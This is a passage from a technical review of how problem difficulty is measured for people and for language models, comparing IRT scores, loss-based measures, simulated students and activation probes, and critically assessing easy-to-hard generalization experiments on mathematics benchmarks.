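If every model attempts every problem, the Rasch model ranks the problems by the share of models that solved them, regardless of which models those were, just as it does with solve rates from a single contest. Kordi and colleagues present IRT as an improvement on average accuracy, but their ten groups should be almost identical to groups based on average accuracy. IRT makes a difference when some results are missing, or when the IRT model has an extra parameter for how sharply each problem separates stronger solvers from weaker ones.

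Kordi and colleagues tried such extra parameters and rejected them. The most flexible version they tested gives each problem its own ceiling, so that even a perfect solver might succeed only some of the time. It placed problems that no model had solved near the middle of the difficulty scale. A ceiling of zero explains universal failure just as well as extreme difficulty does, so the data no longer move the difficulty estimate away from average.

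They checked their difficulty scores on two Qwen3 models they had left out of the fit. Both models' accuracy fell as the groups got harder, so the scores also worked for newer models. But the check compares only whole groups, so two problems within a group, or in neighbouring groups, could easily be in the wrong order.

In a second check, they refitted the scores with random subsets of 25%, 50% and 75% of the models. The rankings correlated with the full ranking at 0.998 or higher. This shows they had enough models, but not that a different kind of model would produce the same ranking, because a random quarter of a leaderboard contains much the same mix of models as the rest, and its results also formed part of the full ranking.

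*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) shows how repetitive a mix of models can be. Its 1,000 leaderboard models included 869 distinct ones, from only 50 combinations of model family and size. Difficulty estimates from two random halves of the 1,000 still agreed at 0.992 across 14,042 general-knowledge questions. When Li and colleagues fitted IRT to Qwen models alone, the correlation between estimated difficulty and human difficulty ratings was 0.28, down from 0.34 for their full pool of 35 models.

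Some methods may be less sensitive to the choice of models in the pool. *RankLLM* (2026) estimates question difficulty and model ability together without the IRT formula, and reports that its scores for 35,550 questions stayed stable when the pool of 30 models changed. The scores might still change with later models.

### Loss, and measures that need no answer key

A pass rate measures only how often a model produces the right answer. For a short answer, a researcher can often calculate the probability that the model assigned to it, even if the model never produced it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, usually measured in bits. A right answer with probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, one with probability 1/1,000 has a loss of about 10 bits, and one with probability 1/1,000,000 has a loss of about 20 bits. The last two would probably both have a pass rate of zero in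 64 attempts, but their losses differ by about 10 bits.

Minimum description length applies the same idea to a model that is still learning. Imagine that a sender and a receiver have the same list of questions and identical untrained models, and the sender wants to transmit the answers in as few bits as possible. The sender encodes the first batch using the model's probabilities. Both then train their models on that batch, and the sender encodes the next batch with the improved model. The total number of bits sent is the description length.

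Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Without learning, each answer takes 1 bit to encode, for a total of 1,000 bits. If training on the first 200 answers reduces this to 0.2 bits for each of the others, the total is 200 + 800 × 0.2 = 360 bits. A low total means the model learned the pattern from few examples. To score a single problem, a researcher can train models on different amounts of other data and average their losses on that problem's answer.

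In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov used description length to study what language models represent. Ethan Perez and colleagues used it to study datasets in 2021. Hase and colleagues added a loss-based measure to their six measures of difficulty for people.

Loss measures difficulty less well when a problem needs several steps of reasoning. If the model has to answer immediately, the loss partly measures how easy the answer is to guess, and small whole numbers are easy to guess. If the researcher measures the loss on a full written solution, a long solution usually has a higher total loss than a short one, and a model that would have used a different valid method looks worse than it is. Training many models is also expensive. Kordi and colleagues object that a related measure describes how much one class of model can learn from the data, which may differ from the difficulty of the task.

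All these measures require knowing the right answer, but Zhou and colleagues also tried one that doesn't. They drew eight answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and measured how varied they were on a scale from 0, when all eight agree, to 1, when all eight differ. Two different answers given four times each would score 1/3. But a problem also scores 0, as if it were easy, when the model makes the same mistake all eight times.

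Bao and colleagues reworded each problem in seven ways and counted how often a model's answers disagreed. The rate of disagreement correlated with the error rate of the other models in the pool at 0.53 on HARP and 0.56 on the AMC problems. The model's average uncertainty about its next word had much weaker correlations, at 0.24 and 0.26. In one example, Qwen3-8B got a problem wrong that the other seven models got right, but it answered all seven rewordings correctly. Its consistency across the rewordings correctly suggested that the problem was easy for the other models, even though its original answer was wrong.

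### Models that play students

A researcher may want to know how hard a problem is for people without having people try it. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 631 multiple-choice math questions from a national assessment of American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. The share of students who answered each question correctly is public.

Acquaye and colleagues asked ten open models what percentage of students would get each question right. The correlations with the real percentages were between −0.14 and 0.14, and GPT-4o did little better. The researchers then had the models play 300 students at four skill levels and counted how many of these simulated students got each question right. With a combination of three Gemma models, the correlations were 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. These figures are probably a little too high, because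 the researchers chose the three models that had done best on the same questions. Averaging all ten models gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.74.

Models that were worse at mathematics often simulated students better. Llama-3.3-70B could answer 92% of the questions itself, but it simulated students poorly, perhaps because it had trouble making realistic mistakes. However, mathematical ability did not reliably predict how well a model simulated students. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-27B could answer 81% and 83% of the questions, but the Gemma model simulated students much better, so a model's family may matter as much as its ability.

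The simulated students also tended to make different mistakes from real students. Their most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31 to 47% of questions, compared with 20 to 25% expected by chance. They are therefore of little use for learning which mistakes people make, or which they would overlook in another person's work.

In *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, Ormerod and Kim (2026) of the College Board, which runs the SAT, used real students' responses to train a language model to simulate students. They had data on 10.2 million responses to 3,633 math questions. They gave the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B the correct answer and an ability level, and trained it to predict how often students at that level would choose each option. They then used its predictions to calculate the difficulty of 730 new questions. These estimates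 had a correlation of 0.85 with difficulties based on real responses, compared with 0.68 and 0.75 for two models that predicted difficulty directly from the question.

A model that is given the answer does not have to solve the problem or simulate being unable to. But it still has to learn from records of many people's attempts at similar questions. No such records exist for research mathematics, so this method cannot estimate human solve rates there.

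### Scores change when the models do

Apart from the simulations of students, all these scores describe difficulty for particular models. A model-based score can go out of date as newer models appear.

Under the Rasch formula, a model's attempts are less useful for ranking problems that are far too easy for it. Suppose two problems have difficulties of 0 and 1. A model of ability 0 solves the first 50% of the time and the second 27% of the time, so 64 attempts at each will usually put them in the right order. A model of ability 5 solves them 99.3% and 98.2% of the time. In 64 attempts at each, it would fail the first 0.4 times on average and the second 1.2 times, so their order would depend largely on chance. Very weak models also rank problems poorly, because they fail nearly all of them.

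Labiad and colleagues looked for problems in the MATH test set that a model failed in all of 100 attempts. They found 493 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 178 for one with 32 billion, both from 2024. A label such as "no model solves this" needs a date and a list of models.

Training can change the order of problems by difficulty as well as the scores themselves, for example by making models much better at long calculations but only slightly better at geometry. The order would stay the same if better models differed only in having higher ability on the same scale. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that changes in models' capabilities or training data could alter their scores.

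Mistakes in the answer key also distort the scores, because models that solve the problem correctly get no credit and the problem looks extremely hard. Kordi and colleagues found five wrongly labelled questions in the hardest tenth of GSM8K, less than 4% of that group, so wrong keys do not explain most of the difficulty there. They may matter more with stronger models, which solve more of the difficult problems, so that those with wrong keys make up a larger share of the rest. A marking program that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format can have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues used several programs and two language models as backups to reduce such errors.

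Memorization can make a problem look easier than it is, because a model that saw the problem during training may answer it correctly even if it could not otherwise solve it. Kordi and colleagues could not rule this out for their public test questions. Adding more models to the pool would not average out this error if many of them trained on the same web pages.

### When the same models set the difficulty and judge the answers

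Zhou and colleagues used the pass rates of 15 models to define how hard each problem was, then had the same models judge whether proposed solutions were correct. This makes it difficult to tell whether problems that are harder to solve are also harder to supervise, or whether the experiment partly measured the same thing twice.

Suppose each model judges a solution by solving the problem itself and accepting the solution only if the answers match. It then accepts a correct solution exactly when its own answer is right, so the share of correct solutions it accepts on any problem equals its pass rate on that problem. Averaged over all 15 models, this share equals the difficulty score that Zhou and colleagues assigned to the problem, so a graph of one against the other would be a straight line whatever the problems were about.

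Real model judges can also check the steps of a solution, so the connection is looser than this. But Zhou and colleagues' case studies suggest that the judges tended to work out their own answers for comparison. If such judges reject more correct solutions to "harder" problems, that is useful to know for anyone who relies on them, but it is much weaker evidence that people find it harder to judge solutions to problems that are hard for people to solve.

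In their study of confidence, Bao and colleagues left out the model they were examining when they calculated difficulty. This removes the direct overlap, but models with similar training may still fail on the same problems for the same reasons. Zhou and colleagues repeated their main analyses with the measure based on varied answers and found the same trends, but the model that supplied those answers was also one of the 15 judges. Human solve rates, or pass rates from model families that do none of the judging, would be a more independent test.

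## How far the measures of difficulty agree

Different measures of difficulty rank problems quite differently, so researchers cannot simply use whichever is easiest to obtain. On mathematics problems, correlations between human-based and model-based measures mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.6, and some are close to zero. Narrow samples, coarse labels and noisy scores explain part of this disagreement, but probably not all of it.

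### The reported correlations

Most of these studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same problems. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Hase and colleagues calculated how closely pairs of their seven difficulty measures agree, and they describe the agreement as fairly low. They conclude that the measures capture different aspects of difficulty. But the accuracy of the model Llama 2 70B fell as problems got harder on almost every measure, so two measures can both predict a model's mistakes even if they agree only weakly. They could not compare every pair because no dataset had all seven measures. For example, no dataset had both school grade and the number of reasoning steps.

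Later studies give figures for mathematics:

| Study | Problems | Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | 500 from HARP | Assigned level; share of eight models that failed | 0.354 |
| Bao and colleagues | 500 from the AMC set of Easy2Hard-Bench | Difficulty based on human solve rates; share of eight models that failed | 0.535 |
| Li and colleagues | 2,000 from DeepMath | Rating on the AoPS scale; share of 35 models that failed | 0.336 |
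| Li and colleagues | The same 2,000 | Rating on the AoPS scale; IRT difficulty for models | 0.342 |
| Kordi and colleagues | 1,319 from GSM8K | Number of steps; IRT difficulty for models | 0.49 |
| Kordi and colleagues | 1,324 from MATH | Number of steps; IRT difficulty for models | −0.08 |
| Kordi and colleagues | The same 1,324 | Length of answer; IRT difficulty for models | 0.56 |
| Helzerman and colleagues | 360 from the Putnam | AoPS level; human scores | 0.80 |
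| Helzerman and colleagues | The same 360 | AoPS level; length of models' solutions | below 0.10 |

The two Putnam figures are ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of their ranks.

Step counts predict how difficult problems are for models fairly well on GSM8K and not at all on MATH. One likely reason is that GSM8K problems are chains of simple arithmetic, where each step adds a chance of error. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would solve a two-step problem 90% of the time and an eight-step problem 66% of the time. In competition problems like those in MATH, the hard part is often finding the method, and the solution may then be short.

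The correlation of 0.56 between answer length and difficulty is less certain. Kordi and colleagues report it in their main text, but write in an appendix caption that answer length consistently correlates negatively with difficulty. Even if 0.56 is right, some of the correlation may come from marking, since a program has more ways to wrongly reject a long answer.

Li and colleagues describe the DeepMath ratings as human difficulty, but a language model appears to have assigned them, using the AoPS scale as a guide. The correlations of about 0.34 may therefore compare one model's ratings with other models' results. The same team also averaged the models' accuracy at each rating and found a correlation of −0.515 between rating and average accuracy, which is negative because accuracy falls as difficulty rises. Although this correlation is larger in magnitude, the published coefficients fit a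 comparison of just ten ratings, with 34 of the 45 possible pairs in the expected order. The figures for 2,000 separate problems are more informative, because with only ten points a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

### The Putnam and the effect of a narrow range

The Putnam results seem to show the sharpest difference between people and models. Helzerman and colleagues gave six language models Putnam problems rated 7, 8 or 9 on the AoPS scale. Human scores fell steeply from level 7 to level 9, but the models' accuracy was about the same at all three levels. Neither the length of a model's solution nor the probability of its least likely word varied with the level.

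The same models did become less accurate at higher levels on datasets with a wider range. Whether a model's answer was right accounted for 13.5% of the variation in level on HARP and 4.7% on Omni-MATH, equivalent to correlations of about 0.37 and 0.22. The length of the solution accounted for more of the variation, 17.5% on HARP and 6.4% on Omni-MATH.

A narrow range of difficulty lowers a correlation even if the underlying relation stays the same. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but predicts it much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. If *r* is the correlation in the full population, and difficulty varies only *u* times as much in the sample, the expected correlation is

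*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If the relation between two measures is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, a correlation of 0.7 would fall to 0.44 in a sample with half the spread, and to 0.24 in one with a quarter of the spread.

Difficulty levels on the Putnam probably vary between a third and a half as much as those across Omni-MATH. The formula would then reduce Omni-MATH's 0.22 to between 0.07 and 0.11. So the models' flat results on the Putnam are roughly what the weak relationship between difficulty and results on Omni-MATH would predict, and they do not show that difficulty suddenly stops affecting models' results on very hard problems.

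The human correlation was 0.80 over the same narrow range, so the range doesn't fully explain the difference. Some of the rest comes from how people and models were scored. A human score averages many entrants, while each model had one attempt at each problem. AoPS levels also follow a problem's position in the exam paper, and people have less time and energy for later problems, whereas a model attempts each problem separately. Examiners marked people's written proofs, while an automatic checker that agrees with human graders only 86% of the time judged the models' answers.

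None of the six models was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work at length before answering. Much stronger models now exist, and this study does not show whether their failures follow the human order of difficulty more closely.

The range of difficulty was narrow in other studies too. Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 problems from MATH, so their −0.08 is weak evidence about whether step counts would separate a level 1 problem from a level 5 one. Bao and colleagues sampled problems evenly across each dataset's difficulty range, but their HARP problems were all multiple-choice, which excludes the AIME. The AMC set of Easy2Hard-Bench includes both AIME and HMMT problems. This difference may be one reason for the lower correlation on HARP.

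### Reading difficulty from a model's activations

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) tested whether a problem's difficulty can be predicted from a model's activations before the model starts writing its answer. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing text.

One study predicted difficulty from language models' activations using a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For each of two datasets, the researchers fitted the weights to the known difficulty scores of 400 problems and predicted the scores of another 100, repeating this until they had predicted all 500. The scores came from human solve rates for the AMC set of Easy2Hard-Bench, and from language models' results for GSM8K. Across the models tested, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human-based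 scores and 0.58 with the model-based ones.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty much better than they represent difficulty for other models. However, the human scores are for AMC problems and the model scores are for GSM8K problems. The AMC set runs from short school questions to advanced competition problems, which differ in topic and wording as well as difficulty, so a probe could do well by recognising what sort of contest a problem came from. GSM8K contains only grade-school word problems, so it offers fewer such clues. A model with only half a billion parameters reached 0.84 on the AMC set, which suggests the probes may rely on these clues.

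They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to MATH problems at levels 3 to 5. Its accuracy on 500 MATH test problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. They fitted new probes after each training step. The probes' predictions of human-based scores stayed stable or improved, but their predictions of model-based scores got worse in the model's early and middle layers, by up to half. After removing the overall trend over training, they found that test accuracy tended to be higher at steps where the probes predicted human-based scores better. It tended to be lower at steps where they predicted model-based scores better, though this relation was weaker.

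Training changed how well a probe could recover the ratings, not the ratings themselves. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens a stable signal of human-rated difficulty and overwrites a noisy signal of model-based difficulty. Another possible explanation is that training on competition problems changed how the model represents grade-school problems, regardless of how their difficulty was rated. Fitting probes to both kinds of score on the same problems would help separate these explanations. The main result also comes from a single training run of one small model.

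### Coarse labels and noisy scores

Two measures of the same thing would still disagree if either were crude. Suppose two fine-grained, bell-shaped scores have a correlation of 0.7. Replacing one of them with five equal-sized groups lowers the correlation only to about 0.66. Replacing it with two equal-sized groups, "easy" and "hard", lowers it to 0.56, and splitting both scores this way lowers it to 0.49.

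The levels in HARP and Omni-MATH also differ, although both draw on the AoPS ratings. Helzerman and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to predict a problem's level from its text and a worked solution. On a scale of levels 1 to 6, a version trained on HARP predicted the exact level for 37% of Omni-MATH problems, and one trained on Omni-MATH did so for 29% of HARP problems. Predictions were off by about one level on average.

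Noise is a larger problem for some scores, and it can easily look like a real difference. Li and colleagues describe two questions that were each solved by 13 of the 35 models but had IRT difficulties of 0.599 and 0.778. They attribute the gap to stronger models having solved the first question. But they used the Rasch model, under which only the number of successes matters here, so the gap must come from elsewhere in the procedure. They had added 400 simulated students with partly random answers, and chance in those answers could easily produce a gap of this size.

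Statisticians describe noise by a measure's reliability, which is the correlation to expect between two independent repeats of the same measurement. A reliability of 1 means no noise. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction that estimates what the correlation between two measures would be without noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first × reliability of second).

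For the AMC problems, the observed correlation was 0.535. If both measures had a reliability of 0.8, the corrected value would be

0.535 / √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.535 / 0.8 ≈ 0.67.

The 0.8 is an assumption, but there is some evidence about the models' reliability. Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and found a median correlation between the groups of 0.818 on the AMC problems and 0.463 on HARP. A pool of eight is more reliable than a pool of four, and the usual formula for doubling the size of a test, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), gives reliabilities of about 0.90 for the AMC problems and 0.63 for HARP. Lucky guesses on HARP's multiple-choice questions may account for some of the difference.

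No comparable figure exists for the human-based scores on these problems. The corrected correlation therefore depends on what one assumes about them:

| Assumed reliability of the human-based scores | AMC problems | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Noise is unlikely to explain all the disagreement. If it did, the reliability of the human-based scores would have to be as low as about 0.32 on the AMC problems and 0.20 on HARP. If errors are independent, a measure with a reliability of 0.2 cannot have a correlation above √0.2, or about 0.45, with any other measure. But the AoPS ratings, which HARP's levels draw on, had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores on the Putnam.

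These corrections are approximate. Spearman derived the formula for ordinary correlations, and it assumes that errors in one measure are unrelated to errors in the other. A wrong answer key breaks this assumption because it makes a problem look harder for both people and models. The calculation also treats every difference between models as noise, but correcting for those differences is inappropriate when the goal is only to measure what is hard for these eight models.

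The choice of problems also adds uncertainty. The 95% intervals are 0.467 to 0.598 for the AMC problems and 0.282 to 0.430 for HARP, both far below 1. The intervals do not overlap, so the gap between the datasets is unlikely to be due to chance in which problems were picked.

Correcting for noise can only move a correlation further from zero, so it could only make the observed correlation of −0.08 for step counts on MATH more negative. Random subsets of the models also gave almost identical rankings in that study, so there was little noise from the choice of models to correct.

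### Easy for people, hard for models, and the reverse

Kordi and colleagues list questions whose labels disagree sharply with their difficulty for models. One, with a high-school label, asks for the smallest sample a polling organisation needs for a margin of error of at most 2.5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.025² = 1,536.64,

which a student has to round up to 1,537. The options include both 1,536 and 1,537. The question was among the hardest tenth for models, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. Rounding may be what caught them. Another question in the hardest tenth, this time from third-grade science, asks what happens to a rolling ball if a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving.

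The format of a problem can also make it harder for models. Many geometry problems in these datasets include a diagram written in Asymptote, a language for drawing figures. A student sees the picture, while a text-only model gets coordinates and drawing commands. Helzerman and colleagues found that models did worse on problems with such code. A geometry problem may therefore be easy for people largely because of a diagram the model cannot see.

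In the other direction, one college-level question was in the easiest tenth for models. It asks what type of enzyme moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another, and the answer is "transferase". Anyone who knows the word can answer at once, and language models have read a great deal of biochemistry. Something similar probably happens in mathematics when a problem depends on a theorem that is in many textbooks but that few contestants have seen.

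### Problems that change sides

Experiments on supervision usually need only two groups of problems, easy and hard. Suppose a researcher ranks problems by two measures and splits each ranking in half. If both scores are bell-shaped and their correlation is *r*, the share of problems that are easy by one measure and hard by the other is arccos(*r*)/180°. For *r* = 0.535, this is 57.7°/180°, or 32%.

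Another approach is to call the lowest 30% of problems easy and the highest 30% hard, and leave out the middle, as Hase and colleagues did for some of their measures. The last column below gives the share of problems in one measure's hard group that would be in the other's easy group.

| Correlation | On opposite sides of a middle split | Hard by one measure, easy by the other, with the middle left out |
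|---|---|---|
| 0.354 (HARP) | 38% | 16% |
| 0.535 (AMC problems) | 32% | 10% |
| 0.67 (AMC problems, after the correction with both reliabilities at 0.8) | 27% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 2% |

If the measures were unrelated, the figures would be 50% and 30%. Splitting the AMC problems in the middle by human solve rate would classify about a third of them differently than splitting them by model failures. Some of these are borderline problems that a small error could move across the line. Leaving out the problems in the middle removes most of the borderline ones, but about one in ten problems that are hard by one measure would still count as easy by the other.

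## What easy-to-hard experiments found and what their difficulty splits assume

A language model trained only on easy problems often does nearly as well on hard ones as a model trained on hard problems. One reason is that training on hard problems often adds little. The benefit of training on easy problems tends to shrink as the test problems get harder, and on competition mathematics it has been small. In all these experiments the hard problems already had reliable answers, so none tested what happens when people cannot supply labels.

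### Chess puzzles and other early tests

Puzzles on the chess website Lichess have ratings based on people's attempts at them. Burns and colleagues used these ratings to test how well models in OpenAI's GPT-4 family could apply what they learned from easy puzzles to hard ones, which they defined as those rated above 2000. For each of six rating limits between 800 and 1300, they fine-tuned models (trained existing models further) on 50,000 puzzles rated below the limit, or 25,000 for the lowest limit, where fewer were available. The easy and hard puzzles are far apart in difficulty for people, since under the standard rating formula a player rated 1300 would solve a puzzle rated 2000 about 2% of the time.

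The fine-tuned models beat the original ones on the test puzzles overall, and often on puzzles rated 1500 or higher too. On the hard puzzles, however, they did about as well as the original models or slightly worse.

Burns and colleagues warn that these ratings may be a poor guide to difficulty for models. The ratings also describe a puzzle's whole sequence of moves, while the models had to find only the first. A puzzle with an obvious first move and difficult later moves would have a high rating but be easy in this test.

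The same team also tried two measures of difficulty on language tasks. In one test, they rated each question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. They kept the number of training examples constant and used only correct labels. Accuracy on the full test set generally rose when they allowed harder examples into the training set, so easy examples were less useful even without labelling errors. But large models trained on easy examples often performed well.

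For the other measure, they had GPT-4 repeatedly pick the easier of two questions and turned its choices into ratings. Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions did very well on the harder ones. But the researchers point out that noise in the ratings could have contributed to this result. If the ratings are partly random, the "easy" training set contains some hard questions and the "hard" test set contains some easy ones, so the two sets differ less in difficulty than their labels suggest. Any inaccurate measure of difficulty can make easy-to-hard generalization look better than it is, which matters because the available measures disagree so often.

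### The supervision gap

A model's accuracy on hard problems after easy training means little without something to compare it with. Hase and colleagues compared it with two other accuracies on the same hard problems. One was the model's accuracy "zero-shot", meaning without any solved examples or extra training. The other was its accuracy after training on hard problems with correct labels. They called the result the supervision gap recovered:

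supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised).

Suppose a model gets 40% of hard problems right zero-shot, 54% after training on easy problems and 60% after training on hard ones. Easy training added 14 points and hard training added 20, so easy training recovered 14/20, or 70%, of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy after hard training.

Most of their results are for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model. In the simplest version of the experiment, "training" meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. In others, they fitted a small classifier to the model's activations or fine-tuned a small set of added weights, using 160 examples. With examples in the prompt, easy data recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on all six measures they highlight.

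The ratio becomes unstable when hard training adds little accuracy. If the three accuracies were 58%, 59.4% and 60%, easy training would again recover 70% of the gap. But one more percentage point of accuracy after easy training would raise the figure to 120%, and one point less would lower it to 20%. In the first example, the same changes would move it only to 75% or 65%. One-point errors are common, because an accuracy of around 50% measured on 603 questions has a standard error of about two points.

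The published intervals are correspondingly wide:

| Questions | Easy and hard groups | Hard test questions | Gap recovered, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grades 3 to 5; grade 8 | 1,588 | 96% ± 10 |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | High school; college | 603 | 97% ± 59 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 2 or 3 steps; 6 to 11 steps | 333 | 79% ± 60 |
| Trivia (StrategyQA) | 1 or 2 facts; 4 or 5 facts | 427 | 72% ± 93 |

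Only the ARC figure is precise. The StrategyQA interval runs from −21% to 165%, so easy examples could be useless or could be better than hard ones. Hase and colleagues nevertheless describe the whole set of results as statistically significant.

GSM8K is the only one of the four datasets made up entirely of mathematics, but its result is further complicated by how much a few worked examples helped. Llama 2 70B solved only 4.8% of all its problems zero-shot, but 56% after seeing eight worked examples. Eight examples are too few to teach a model grade-school arithmetic, so much of this improvement probably came from writing out its reasoning in a suitable form, which easy problems can demonstrate as well as hard ones.

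Hase and colleagues tested a similar explanation on MMLU and StrategyQA, using prompts made of trivial questions in the right format, such as which of four things is usually yellow. Accuracy on hard questions still depended on the difficulty of the examples, so format was not the whole explanation on those two datasets. They did not run this test on GSM8K.

They also tested larger differences in difficulty. For college questions, examples from high school recovered 97% of the performance gap, examples from eighth-grade science 74%, and examples from third-grade science 57%. The third-grade result is surprisingly good, but recovery fell steadily as the examples got easier.

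### A verifier trained on levels 1 to 3

Training a model to judge solutions may carry over to hard problems better than training it to write them. Sun and colleagues tested this on MATH with two sizes of Llemma, a 2023 model specialised in mathematics. They trained a generator to write solutions and a verifier to judge them, both using problems from levels 1 to 3. The best verifier learned both from people's marks on individual steps and from whether final answers were correct.

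The generator then made many attempts at each test problem. Ordinary majority voting picks the most common answer. Weighted voting adds up the verifier's scores for the attempts that gave each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Here, an attempt's score was the product of the verifier's scores for its steps. One test problem concerns a robot that takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to cross a hallway, and asks how long the hallway is. The right answer is 10 metres, because the robot moves at 400 metres an hour and 90 seconds is a fortieth of an hour. But 139 attempts divided 90 by 2.5 without converting the units and gave 36, while only 99 gave 10. The scores totalled 11.3 for 36 and 23.7 for 10, so weighted voting chose the right answer.

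With weighted voting over 1,024 attempts per problem, the larger model reached 52.5% on a standard set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 46.0% for majority voting over 256 attempts. Weighted voting was also more accurate when both methods used the same number of attempts, and its advantage was greater on harder problems. Even the smaller, 7-billion-parameter verifier improved the answers of the 34-billion-parameter generator.

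This is good evidence that a verifier can be useful on problems harder than those it learned from, but weaker evidence of how often the verifier was right. On sets with equal numbers of right and wrong examples, the 7-billion-parameter version judged 80% of steps and 74% of final outcomes correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Sun and colleagues do not report these figures separately for easy and hard problems, but they report that verifiers of this kind generalized to harder problems best in algebra and precalculus, and worst in counting and probability.

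The effect was similar but smaller in programming, where the verifier learned from introductory problems. The larger model solved 18 of 300 interview-level problems with a single attempt at each, and 32 when the verifier chose the best of 16 attempts. On 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from one to three.

### Most of the reinforcement-learning gain was on easy problems

Sun and colleagues next trained the 7-billion-parameter generator by reinforcement learning, using the verifier's scores as rewards. In their best run, accuracy on the 500 test problems rose from 28.8% to 34.0%. They emphasise that this beat the previous best result for a comparable method, which was 33.0% and came from a model trained on problems at all levels. The difference is five problems out of 500, and those 500 include easy problems.

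Accuracy on easy problems rose from 44.1% to 53.8%, but on hard problems it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%. The number of hard problems follows from the overall accuracy. If *h* is the share of hard problems in the test, then

44.1(1 − *h*) + 14.9*h* = 28.8, so *h* = 15.3 / 29.2 ≈ 0.524,

which is 262 problems out of 500. The number of hard problems solved therefore rose from 39 to 42, while the number of easy ones rose from 105 to 128.

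Three extra problems could easily be luck. Even in the best case, where the trained model solved all 39 of the original problems and three new ones, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. A second version of the experiment, which started from a weaker generator, improved somewhat more on hard problems, from 32 solved to 39. On easy problems, the number solved rose from 67 to 108.

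The other runs from the stronger generator make it harder to attribute the results to the verifier. PPO and DPO are reinforcement-learning methods. PPO rewards a model's attempts as it makes them, while DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse attempts.

| Training | Easy solved, of 238 | Hard solved, of 262 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 105 | 39 |
| PPO on easy problems, without the verifier | 121 | 40 |
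| PPO on all problems, with the verifier and easy answers | 128 | 42 |
| PPO on all problems, without the verifier but with all answers | 121 | 35 |
| DPO on easy problems, with the verifier | 128 | 42 |
| DPO on all problems, with the verifier and easy answers | 118 | 28 |

The best PPO run trained on hard problems that only the verifier could score. But DPO got the same results without training on any hard problems, and when Sun and colleagues added them to its training, the DPO model solved 14 fewer hard problems. So these runs give little evidence that a model can get better at hard problems by training on them with rewards from a verifier trained on easy ones.

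Supplying the hard answers didn't help either. PPO with answers at every level solved fewer hard problems than PPO with easy answers alone. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 40 hard problems after training on hard solutions and 39 after training on easy ones. This small model gained almost nothing from hard labels, which is also why its easy-to-hard generalization could be called nearly perfect. Sun and colleagues sensibly chose not to report a share of the gap recovered, because easy training sometimes beat training on everything.

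The hard answers also had a small influence on the runs that were meant to exclude them, because the researchers chose which saved version of each model to keep by its accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems that covered all five levels.

### Training and testing at many levels of difficulty

A study with only two difficulty groups cannot show how quickly the benefit fades between them. Ding and colleagues divided their training problems into seven groups by difficulty, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model across the full range of difficulty. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo for AMC-type competition problems and GSM8K, and small GPT-2 models for chess puzzles. For comparison, they trained another model on a random mixture of the same size.

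Compared with the model trained on the mixture, the models did best on problems close in difficulty to those they had trained on. On a chart of training difficulty against test difficulty, this appears as a ridge along the diagonal. The ridge is wider for chess. On the two mathematics datasets, training on harder problems gave worse results than training on the mixture.

Kordi and colleagues sorted problems into ten difficulty groups using the results of thousands of language models. They fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Improvements over zero-shot accuracy were largest in neighbouring groups and shrank with distance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby groups but much worse from about the middle of the scale upwards. Some models fell below their zero-shot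 accuracy. Training on hard problems did not reliably help with easy ones either.

The mathematics results in this study are less certain than the overall pattern. Each tenth of GSM8K or MATH contains only about 132 problems, so an accuracy of around 50% has a standard error of more than four percentage points. The researchers also limited answers to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which is short for a competition problem, and a model that needed a longer answer would have failed regardless of its training. Their MATH problems were all from level 5, so even the easiest tenth would belong to the hard group in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

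### Measure, training method or model?

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated how well models generalize because they relied mainly on human measures of difficulty, sorted problems into only two or three groups, and covered fewer kinds of task. The first reason doesn't fit all the evidence. Ding and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty scores based on human solve rates, and the ridge still appeared. Hase and colleagues also got good results with a measure based on models' losses. The choice between human and model-based measures is therefore unlikely to explain the conflict by itself.

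The number of groups matters more. Pooling problems into two broad groups can hide a gradual decline, and Hase and colleagues found such a decline themselves when they trained on third-grade questions. But the studies also compared their models with different things:

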